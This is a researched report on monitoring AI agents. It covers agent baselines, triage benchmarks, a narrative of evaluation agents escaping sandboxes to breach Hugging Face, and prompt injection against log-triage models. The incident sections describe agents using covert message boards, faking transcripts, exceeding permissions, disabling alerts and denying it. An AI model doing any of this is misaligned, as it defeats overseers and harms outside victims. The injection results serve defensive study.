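*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46 percent of security professionals in a November 2026 survey said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software, ran the survey. According to *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the survey asked how effectively organisations could establish and maintain such baselines. Nearly half of the respondents answered "not at all", but about two in five answered "very" or "extremely". Companies with single-purpose agents may well find the task much easier than those with coding agents.

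Other answers suggest that respondents misjudge their own readiness. About 72 percent said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts than by people, but 76 percent kept baselines for people's logins and only about half kept them for agents, service accounts or connections between programs. The 43 percent who planned to invest most in monitoring agents are potential customers for the sponsor.

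An earlier survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that 16 percent of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. Only 8 percent said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. The survey drew 445 responses in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management* cites a survey in which 66 percent of respondents who used agents said agents made intrusion detection difficult. But the explanation it quotes is about attackers who use AI, so the figure does not measure difficulty caused by a company's own agents.

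Complaints about false alarms are much older than AI agents. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99 percent in the title was one analyst's estimate. Another participant reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, so the answers may not be typical.

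In the interviews, analysts distinguished between two kinds of unwanted alert. In one, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In the other, called a "benign trigger", the rule correctly matches the activity it describes, but that activity is legitimate. One company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off a database-attack alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of what analysts called false positives were benign triggers.

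Many of the agent alerts fit this description. The rule about browser passwords correctly detected that a program had decrypted them, and a more accurate rule would have reported the same thing. The analyst still doesn't know why the program did it. The ransomware alert about Claude's installer is closer to a plain mistake, which the rule's vendor can fix.

AI agents also add to an already large number of security alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million network alerts from a single security operations centre between 2018 and 2022. That is about 79,000 alerts a day, so an average day produced more alerts than all the AI-related ones in Intezer's data.

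### How reliably software closes alerts

Fishbein does not report how often Intezer's software closed an alert that it should have escalated. Tests elsewhere give a mixed picture.

In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent recognised 461 of 475 real incidents (97 percent) and rejected 234 of 319 false alarms (73 percent). The paper estimates that experienced analysts, who work under time pressure with incomplete information, recognise 85 to 90 percent of real incidents and reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms.

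Even at those rates, the agent would pass on about 19,000 harmless alerts if it were given Intezer's mix, five times as many as Intezer's software escalated. It would probably catch all 15 attacks or miss one. Intezer's system evidently closed alerts much more readily, but nobody has published how many attacks it missed as a result.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, examined why automated triage fails. They replayed recorded activity from a simulated company through a SIEM and gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The agents could search the logs before deciding. Agents built to each of five common designs missed 40 to 70 percent of the attack alerts.

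The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges. The system has stricter requirements for closing an alert than for escalating it. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts.

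However, the alerts were easier to sort than these results suggest. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2 percent of the attack alerts, with no false alarms and no language model. The test also included only two alerts from an attacker gaining higher privileges, so it shows little about the later steps of an attack. The failures of the five simpler approaches are more informative, because those two rules could have sorted nearly all of the same data.

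*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) reports a test on alerts from a working security operations centre at Baidu, the Chinese technology company. A language model revised its written triage instructions until it missed no threats in a set of past alerts, and was then tested on later ones. It missed no threats in three of the four types of alert but about 19 percent in the fourth, even though it had missed none in the past alerts. The test counted the analysts' decisions as correct, so if the analysts had wrongly dismissed a threat and the model dismissed it too, that would count as a success. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another system, AACT, which learns to close alerts by imitating analysts and so could also copy their mistakes.

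None of these tests focused on alerts caused by AI agents. An analyst's past decisions may be a particularly poor guide to those alerts, because the same command can be routine in one run and the result of a prompt injection in another.

### Exemptions, strict rules and separate environments

The easiest remedy is to stop rules from firing on known agents. If a company exempted every action by a coding agent, most of Intezer's 68,700 noise alerts would probably disappear, but so would many of the 4,200 alerts about unsafe use, including the one about the tunnel to the internet.

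An exemption also hides the activity of an agent that someone has misled. Suppose a text file in a software project contains an instruction for Codex to download a program from an attacker's website. Codex runs the download under the developer's login, so a rule that exempts Codex will miss the attack. The Hacker News makes the same point about hijacked agents, which act inside the user's trusted session.

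Narrower exemptions preserve more detection coverage. The Hacker News describes limiting them to execution rules and basing them on the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from. If downloads from python.org had been exempt, Codex could have fetched its installer, and the rule would still stop downloads from unknown sites, though not a malicious file on a reputable site. Someone must also maintain the list of exemptions as agents and their tools change. This work can quickly reduce alerts when most of them come from a few detections, such as the one behind 55 percent of Intezer's critical verdicts.

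Sophos and The Hacker News both favour keeping the rules for passwords and other credentials strict, whether a person or an agent triggers them. A stolen password is useful to an attacker even if an agent exposed it by accident. In one of Intezer's cases, an agent that needed a single token wrote every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file. A strict rule could have blocked this without anyone deciding whether the agent was compromised.

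But credential access was also the largest category of blocked activity, so this policy leaves much of the noise in place and breaks some legitimate work, such as browser automation. According to Elastic, Claude Code normally reads its own login token from the Mac's password store. A rule against any access to the store would therefore stop the agent from working, but the agent could still work under a rule against copying the whole store.

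Companies can also write rules for risky settings. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* detects coding agents that start with their approval prompts switched off. It flags the danger before any attack, but developers often choose this setting to save time, and in Intezer's data such agents were the largest single source of false positives. An administrator can instead prevent developers from switching off the prompts in Claude Code, but developers are then interrupted more often and may start approving commands without reading them.

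Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The agent then can't reach the user's stored passwords unless somebody provides them, and its actions are easier to tell apart from the user's. A baseline for that environment would describe only the agent's work.

Isolation takes effort to set up, and an agent that must read customer files or send email still needs access to do so. A misled agent can misuse whatever access it has. The company also needs logging inside the isolated environment. In *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes a security chief's example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where the team could see the network traffic but might not be able to tell which agent had caused it. Pogorelec also reports that detection and response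 took an average of 15 hours in a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. By then a temporary environment may be gone, along with any records that nobody copied out of it.

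## Incident reports: which alerts fired and what followed

Intezer's 73,000 alerts about AI tools included no attack by a customer's own agent. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts, so readers can compare each alert with what the agents were doing at the time.

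Monitoring can fail at four points between an event and a response. In a recording failure, the log lacks the event or holds it in a form nobody can read. In a detection failure, the event is in the log but raises no alert. In a correlation failure, alerts fire but nobody notices that they are related. In a response failure, staff know enough to act but don't act in time.

### A test that asked agents to hack

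OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks, to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but could still install software from an internal package server that ran Artifactory.

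According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents tried to find the answers instead of solving the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own attempts, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

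### Notes on the package server

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files to the server, so each note was a permitted action by a valid account. Sharing the login also made the agents harder to tell apart. But they had the login only to fetch software, so a rule that flagged any file they wrote might have caught the practice early. OpenAI now dates the first such file to 20 April. Whether the rule would have been usable depends on how often harmless runs also write files, which OpenAI does not report.

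By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet through a flaw in the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. The July intrusion, about six weeks later, depended on both the message board and the internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no alert at this point and no action by the team.

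### The port sweep on 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the package server and created two administrator accounts. The next day a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and saw that agents were also using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

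The alert was correct, and the responders found its source. OpenAI does not explain why the run continued, but one likely reason is that the test asked agents to hack, so a port sweep looked like part of the job. The alert looked like the "benign triggers" that Alahmadi and colleagues described, but the activity was not harmless. To tell the difference, responders would have had to check whether the agents were attacking only the targets in their tasks.

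Nothing in OpenAI's write-up suggests that the responders found the new administrator accounts that day. Agents kept running commands on the server for another week and shared the results on the message board.

### The outage on 5 July

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the package server unavailable. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that agents had added to the server. The agents had held administrator rights for nine days, and staff found out because the server went down. Agents that generated less traffic would probably not have set off this alert.

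OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' logins and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. It also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaws it knew about. The first attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents again reached an outside website through the package server. By that afternoon they had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names instead of as text in files. A detection that searched files for notes would have missed these messages.

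OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the first message board or see why it mattered. Responders had linked the board to the evaluation on 27 June, but that information had not reached those leaders. Rebuilding the server also left the model unchanged. Some of the agents that built the second message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. Closing the way in and replacing stolen passwords is usually enough to remove an intruder, but these agents brought what they had learned to the clean server.

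### Eleven days before the next alert

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt and two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident at OpenAI. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package server. On 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's systems. On 13 July they stole a key from the package server and used it to forge an administrator login. OpenAI's report mentions no alert during this period.

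Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to an answer fired at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, on unusual identity-related calls linked to the package server's roles. The cause was new activity against OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face intrusion. In one run, agents based on a different internal model had found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create new administrator logins. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a server.

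On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its investigation. These shared identifiers connected the two cases, much as shared identifiers connected the log entries in Graeber's staged examples. Because Hugging Face had OpenAI's server name in its evidence, the companies might eventually have found the link without the alert on 19 July.

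That alert sounds like anomaly detection, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether a baseline or a fixed rule produced it.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers processed a malicious dataset and returned secrets from its own configuration. Agents ran their first command on a server that afternoon, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of servers. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about 58 hours after the first secrets leaked.

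Hugging Face's monitoring collects signals from several security tools and passes them to a language model for triage. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the correlation of these signals with revealing the intrusion. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident published by the Cloud Security Alliance, writes on the SANS website that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. The incident is good evidence that correlating weak signals can reveal an attack nobody has seen before, but it is a single case, and Hugging Face does not report how many harmless cases the same system flags.

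The discovery did not reach a person quickly enough. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the software correlated the signals correctly but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also reports that the correlation engine detected the attack. noze disagrees, saying that correlation was what was missing. Hugging Face's own disclosure attributes the discovery to correlation, which fits Hatagale's and Kaspersky's accounts better.

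The remedy depends on which version is right. Better linking would not help if the software had already detected the attack without alerting anyone. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. This works only if the software rates the signal as high-severity, and by Hatagale's account that rating was one of the steps that failed.

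Earlier paging could have made a large difference, because about 66 percent of the actions investigators later recovered took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Someone paged at midday on Saturday could have stepped in before the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers. Someone responding as late as Sunday morning could still have prevented the copying of private source code, which began early on Monday.

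OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Responders investigated all three, and OpenAI does not attribute any delay to staffing. But agents work as fast on weekends as on weekdays, so a company that runs them through the weekend needs people available who can stop them.

### Rebuilding the intrusion from 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from 17,613 actions, which investigators sorted into about 6,280 groups. The exact count of actions comes from the interactive replay of the same name.

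Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer of another cloud provider had left open to the internet, and they used it as a base. According to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while stopping the attack. Staff then matched the entries with records from their own servers. If the agents had deleted those logs, the reconstruction would have been much less complete. About 4,900 of the recovered actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, so most of them probably left no trace in the company's own logs.

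At one minute per action, an analyst would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them all. Hugging Face used language models to rebuild the timeline and list the exposed credentials, and it reports that this took hours instead of days.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help, because it had to submit real attack commands and the commercial services' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Lee advises security teams to choose and test such a model before they need one, which would be harder for a small company without suitable hardware.

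Some of the evidence was also unreadable at first because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team eventually recovered. A company that replaced only those would have left the other three quarters usable. The investigators could read the rest because the agents had left the encryption key in their own logs.

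Lee writes that the agents also scattered across the systems pieces of benchmark code that looked like real malware. Hugging Face could not reliably tell the difference, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

### Noise that hides an attack and gives it away

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and Hatagale counts only 56, about 0.3 percent, that sent data out. Hugging Face argues that the failed attempts hid the successful path (quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). A system that judges one action at a time would have to recognise those 56 among thousands.

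But failures are also a signal. Kaspersky points out that legitimate work rarely causes hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes, and recommends automatically raising an alert's priority when the volume of events jumps. Elastic lists other signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, such as agents repeating an action that had already succeeded or following a skilful step with a malformed command. Elastic suggests using these as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking. That seems right, since Sophos found harmless coding agents that also kept retrying after a rule blocked them.

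Elastic matched its own detection rules to each stage of the intrusion and replayed the attack through its alert-linking software, using public reports and mock data. This shows that the rules describe the right kinds of behaviour, but not when they would have fired on Hugging Face's systems or how many other alerts would have been waiting for review at the time.

Hatagale suggests a better use for the published record. A company could run the recorded actions through its own monitoring and note which one first raises an alert. If the first alert came at action 11,000, it would be too late to be of much use. The company would also have to check that the same detection raises no alerts when its servers process ordinary datasets.

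### Where each stage broke down

The table separates the failures at the two companies. Under "recording", "worked" means that investigators could find the events later, even if responders didn't have the logs at the time.

| Stage | Recording | Detection | Correlation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: notes in May | Worked | No alert reported, though a team noticed | The team's observations did not lead to a wider investigation | No action reported |
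| OpenAI: 27 June | Worked | Caught the sweep but not the new administrator accounts | Linked the sweep to the evaluation and the message board | Let the run continue |
| OpenAI: 5 July | Worked | Nine days late | Leaders did not know about the message board | Rebuilt the server but kept the model |
| OpenAI: 8 to 13 July | Worked | No alert reported | Nothing to link | None |
| OpenAI: 19 and 20 July | Worked | Worked | Found the link to Hugging Face in about a day | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours |
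| Hugging Face: 11 to 13 July | Incomplete without the agents' own logs | Worked | Worked, by most accounts | Did not page staff promptly |

On 27 June, staff had a correct alert and knew its source, so a better anomaly score would have changed little. It might have made a large difference from 8 to 13 July, when OpenAI had no alert to act on. Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the breach, because other runs of the same model could have found the same route.

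### An estimate made in hindsight

OpenAI has since expanded a different kind of monitoring, in which software examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first secrets leaked early on 11 July, so the page would have arrived by early on 10 July.

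The estimate is plausible because the agents often stated their intentions. OpenAI found that they were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the software that graded their work. But OpenAI made the estimate after it had studied this incident and revised its monitoring. The report also gives no false-alarm rate for the system, which matters because a monitor can catch almost any past incident if it is sensitive enough.

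A page also has to lead to action. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who are paged should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This favours stopping, unlike the decision on 27 June, which favoured continuing. However, a responder who considered port sweeps normal in a hacking test could still dismiss the alert within that time. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

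OpenAI says this monitoring now covers its frontier models during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training based on rewards), as well as coding agents used inside the company. It says it aims to extend the monitoring to every workload where a model can use tools.

### Three cases with other witnesses

In other incidents, the first useful evidence came from a model provider, a firewall and a software supplier.

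Anthropic described the first case in its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September 2025, it noticed suspicious activity on its service. A group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation while it closed accounts and warned victims.

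The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude it was helping with legitimate security tests. The sustained pattern of activity eventually revealed them. Anthropic could see requests concerning many victims, while each victim could see only the activity that reached its own network. The report doesn't give the campaign's start date, so the delay before detection is unknown.

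*Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent model called ROME. The team first learned of a problem one morning when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They initially suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder.

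The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent's traces showed that it had started the activity without being instructed to. Neither log would have been enough alone, because the firewall log contained no record of the agent's runs and nobody had been searching the traces for this behaviour. The paper does not report how much time passed between the first violation and the explanation.

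The third case involved stolen tokens and no misbehaving agent. Drift, a chat tool sold by Salesloft, connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that thieves used Drift's tokens to export data from many companies from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft.

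Some victims learned of the theft from their suppliers. Cloudflare, an internet company, reported that its data was exported in bulk on 17 August and that Salesforce and Salesloft warned it on 23 August. Cloudflare had not detected the theft itself. The thieves had deleted the export job, but enough log entries remained for Cloudflare to reconstruct what they took. The tokens were genuine and Drift was supposed to read Salesforce data, so only a change in where the requests came from or how much data they took could have revealed the theft. A baseline for this one non-human account might have caught the large export, but the export took only a few minutes, so an alert would probably have come too late to stop it.

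### Incidents that nobody reports

Every case here became public because somebody eventually noticed it. Suppose that agents leak data at ten companies, three find out, and all three publish reports. Each report will describe how the company discovered the leak, so a reader might conclude that monitoring usually works. The true detection rate would be 30 percent, but the reader couldn't learn that from the reports, because the other seven companies wouldn't know they had a leak to report.

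The known delays have a similar bias. The 12 days before Drift's tokens were cancelled and the nine days of unnoticed administrator access at OpenAI both come from incidents that people found. Intrusions that are still undetected, including any that have lasted a year, are missing from these figures.

The agents in these reports were also conspicuous. They overloaded a server, scanned a network, tried to mine cryptocurrency or took thousands of actions over a weekend. An agent that sent one wrong file to the wrong address would be much less likely to appear in an incident report, so the published cases probably make agents' misconduct look more conspicuous than it usually is.

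The reports also omit how many similar alerts were harmless. The decision to let the run continue on 27 June looks poor now, but OpenAI has not published how often its hacking tests set off such alerts without further trouble. If 99 of 100 port sweeps stayed within the limits of the test, stopping every run would have meant 99 needless interruptions to prevent one incident. That might still be worthwhile, but nobody can judge without knowing how many alerts were harmless.

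Companies can find some missed incidents by searching old records. After July, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions from millions of earlier runs and found cheating and unauthorised messages between agents during training. Such a search finds only behaviour that the searchers can describe, in logs the company still has.

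## Attacks on the monitoring system itself

A search of old records is also reliable only if nobody has tampered with them. Someone who breaks into the insurance company has a strong reason to tamper, because altering the logs, or the software that reads them, can hide everything else they do. The SIEM is also a valuable target in itself because it collects data from nearly every system, and some companies let it lock accounts or cut machines off from the network.

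The monitoring system is also unusually exposed because attackers supply some of the data it analyses. Anyone who tries to log in to a company's website chooses the username that appears in the log, even if the login fails. Software then ranks and summarises the entries, and its output determines which events an analyst looks at.

Shifting a baseline or imitating normal activity leaves the monitoring software intact. Other attacks disable, overload or deceive it.

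### Deleted logs, disabled alerts and forged entries

An intruder with administrator rights can often stop a sensor, delete its log or switch off an alert. AI agents sometimes interfere with monitoring too. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent later denied doing so. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in one case an agent running on GPT Sol 6.1 disabled automatic alerts.

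It can be hard to tell whether an agent means to hide something. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) describes the firm Asymmetric Security's analysis of OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to government websites. The agents opened private accounts with a web analytics service, which concealed their searches, and created temporary email inboxes, one of them set to delete itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents meant to cover their tracks. Either way, an investigator who arrived after 48 hours could not have examined that inbox. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests.

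Forged entries can be harder to notice than missing ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that agents in the July incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The agents wrongly believed that the software scoring ExploitGym would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way. They found ways to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained faked parts, all on a small scale. An anomaly detector given a transcript with a faked command would score that command and have no record of the real one.

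The basic defence is to deny monitored accounts permission to change logs or alert settings, and to keep a second record outside their reach, such as an endpoint sensor's record of the commands that actually ran. Restricting permissions slows maintenance, because an engineer whose agent proposes removing a noisy alert has to get someone else's approval. An administrator who controls both records could still falsify them.

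### The delay between an event and its log entry

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in several sensors that record activity on Linux computers. These programs put each event in a queue before writing it to disk. An intruder who gains full control of the computer quickly enough can remove traces of the break-in from the queue before they reach the log. Other researchers had already demonstrated this attack.

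Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a recorder that runs in the core of the operating system and updates a cryptographic tag as each event occurs. An intruder can still alter the queue, but the tag will no longer match. This works only if the tag is computed before the intruder gains full control. Special hardware can close this gap completely by storing each event before the computer continues, but this slows the computer and is impractical for most cloud services.

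A flaw in the SIEM could do more damage, because the SIEM holds records from the whole company. It also parses text from outsiders, so an attacker might be able to exploit a parsing bug just by triggering a log entry. Installing updates promptly helps, and so does giving the SIEM read-only access to other systems, although it then can't lock a stolen account by itself. A second sensor from another maker could keep recording if the first failed, but the company would have more software to buy and update.

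### Floods of events and alerts

Recorders can also lose data under heavy load. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, existing recorders lost 31 to 98 percent of the data, while Nitro lost almost none. The load came from test programs, but an attacker who could create similar traffic might get the same result. If a recorder lost 98 percent of events at random, an intrusion of ten events would have an 82 percent chance of leaving no record. At 31 percent, the chance would be less than one in 100,000.

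People can process less than software can, and an attacker could cause alert fatigue on purpose. Suppose the insurance company's analysts can read 100 alerts a day, and an attacker raises the daily total to 1,000, four of which come from the real intrusion. If the analysts choose at random, they have about a 34 percent chance of reading at least one of those four.

Grouping alerts by cause is a partial defence. If most of the flood comes from one rule and one network address, the software can show those alerts as a single case. But the attacker can vary the rules and addresses, or hide a real step among harmless alerts of the same kind. The company could also reserve some analysts for its most sensitive systems, although they would have less to do on quiet days. It could treat a sudden jump in alerts as a warning in itself, but a faulty software update could cause the same jump.

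### Instructions hidden in log fields

Using a language model to triage logs adds another weakness, because an attacker can put instructions in a log field for the model to read. This is prompt injection, as in the earlier example of an agent that handled a complaint.

The security company Tenable's advisory *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes this problem in Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that analyses cloud logs. If a user asked the assistant to analyse a log containing an attacker's instructions, the attacker could potentially misuse Gemini's connections to other services or lead the user to a convincing phishing link. Tenable rated the flaw's severity as medium and later reported in *The Trifecta* that the flaw no longer exists.

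Another security company found a similar problem in a Microsoft product that summarises Windows event logs. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided that the problem did not meet the threshold for an immediate fix.

The program that writes the log can also be at fault. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, reports that older versions of OpenClaw, an AI assistant, copied unfiltered text from incoming connections into their logs. According to OpenClaw's advisory, the impact was limited unless a language model or other automation read those logs. Unfiltered logging that once posed little risk can therefore become a security flaw when a company installs a model to triage its logs.

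### Measured success rates

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well such attacks work against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each test, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which described attacks, and added an instruction to one field of each attack entry. The model then had to label the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. The researchers tried four kinds of instruction and four levels of defence.

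Neither direct orders to ignore earlier instructions nor text that merely looked encoded made the model label any of the 120 attacks in those tests as benign. Its mistakes with other instructions were therefore probably not due to difficult log entries. False claims of authority were most effective at changing labels, and text that imitated the log's formatting was most effective at changing summaries.

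| Defence | Attacks labelled benign after a false claim of authority | Summaries affected by imitated formatting | Average success over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and fixed answer formats | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the attack's strength because they include the two kinds of instruction that nearly always failed. For the two that worked, the average success rate fell from about 51 percent without a defence to 24 percent with fixed answer formats. No defence was best at everything, and the researchers did not test the filter and the fixed formats together. The affected summaries usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it benign, so software that searched for benign verdicts would have missed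 most of them.

These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier research, and it predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 percent of the time, but the real figure was zero. Newer models may likewise resist the instructions that worked on GPT-4o mini, and attackers may find new ones that work.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could act on what they read. Eight models investigated problems in cloud logs that contained planted commands. Each model saw each of 32 malicious texts five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so nothing harmful ran. The table shows how often the first dangerous command a model tried exactly matched the planted one.

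| Model | Allowed to fix problems | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Telling a model not to fix anything was a simple and effective defence for every model except Llama. Detecting the attack was less reliable protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 31 trials. Llama also tried dangerous commands in 44 percent of trials on harmless logs, so some of the risk exists without an attacker.

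Commercial filters for prompt injection hardly helped. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 texts and Google's none, although both detected the same texts outside a log. Shah suggests that timestamps and error messages make a planted command look like a normal part of the log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls.

### Hash chains

Tamper-evident logging doesn't prevent changes to a log, but it makes them visible afterwards. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

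h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its hash, and ‖ joins the previous hash to the new entry.

A toy hash function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Suppose three entries record that an account opened 40, 960 and 35 files on successive days, and the chain starts from 5. An intruder later changes 960 to 45.

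| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 125 | 40 | 125 |
| 2 | 960 | 085 | 45 | 170 |
| 3 | 35 | 480 | 35 | 925 |

The third entry hasn't changed, but its hash no longer matches. With the toy function, it is easy to find a change that leaves both hashes the same, such as changing 960 to 1,960. A real function such as SHA-256 has so many possible values that nobody can find such a change in practice.

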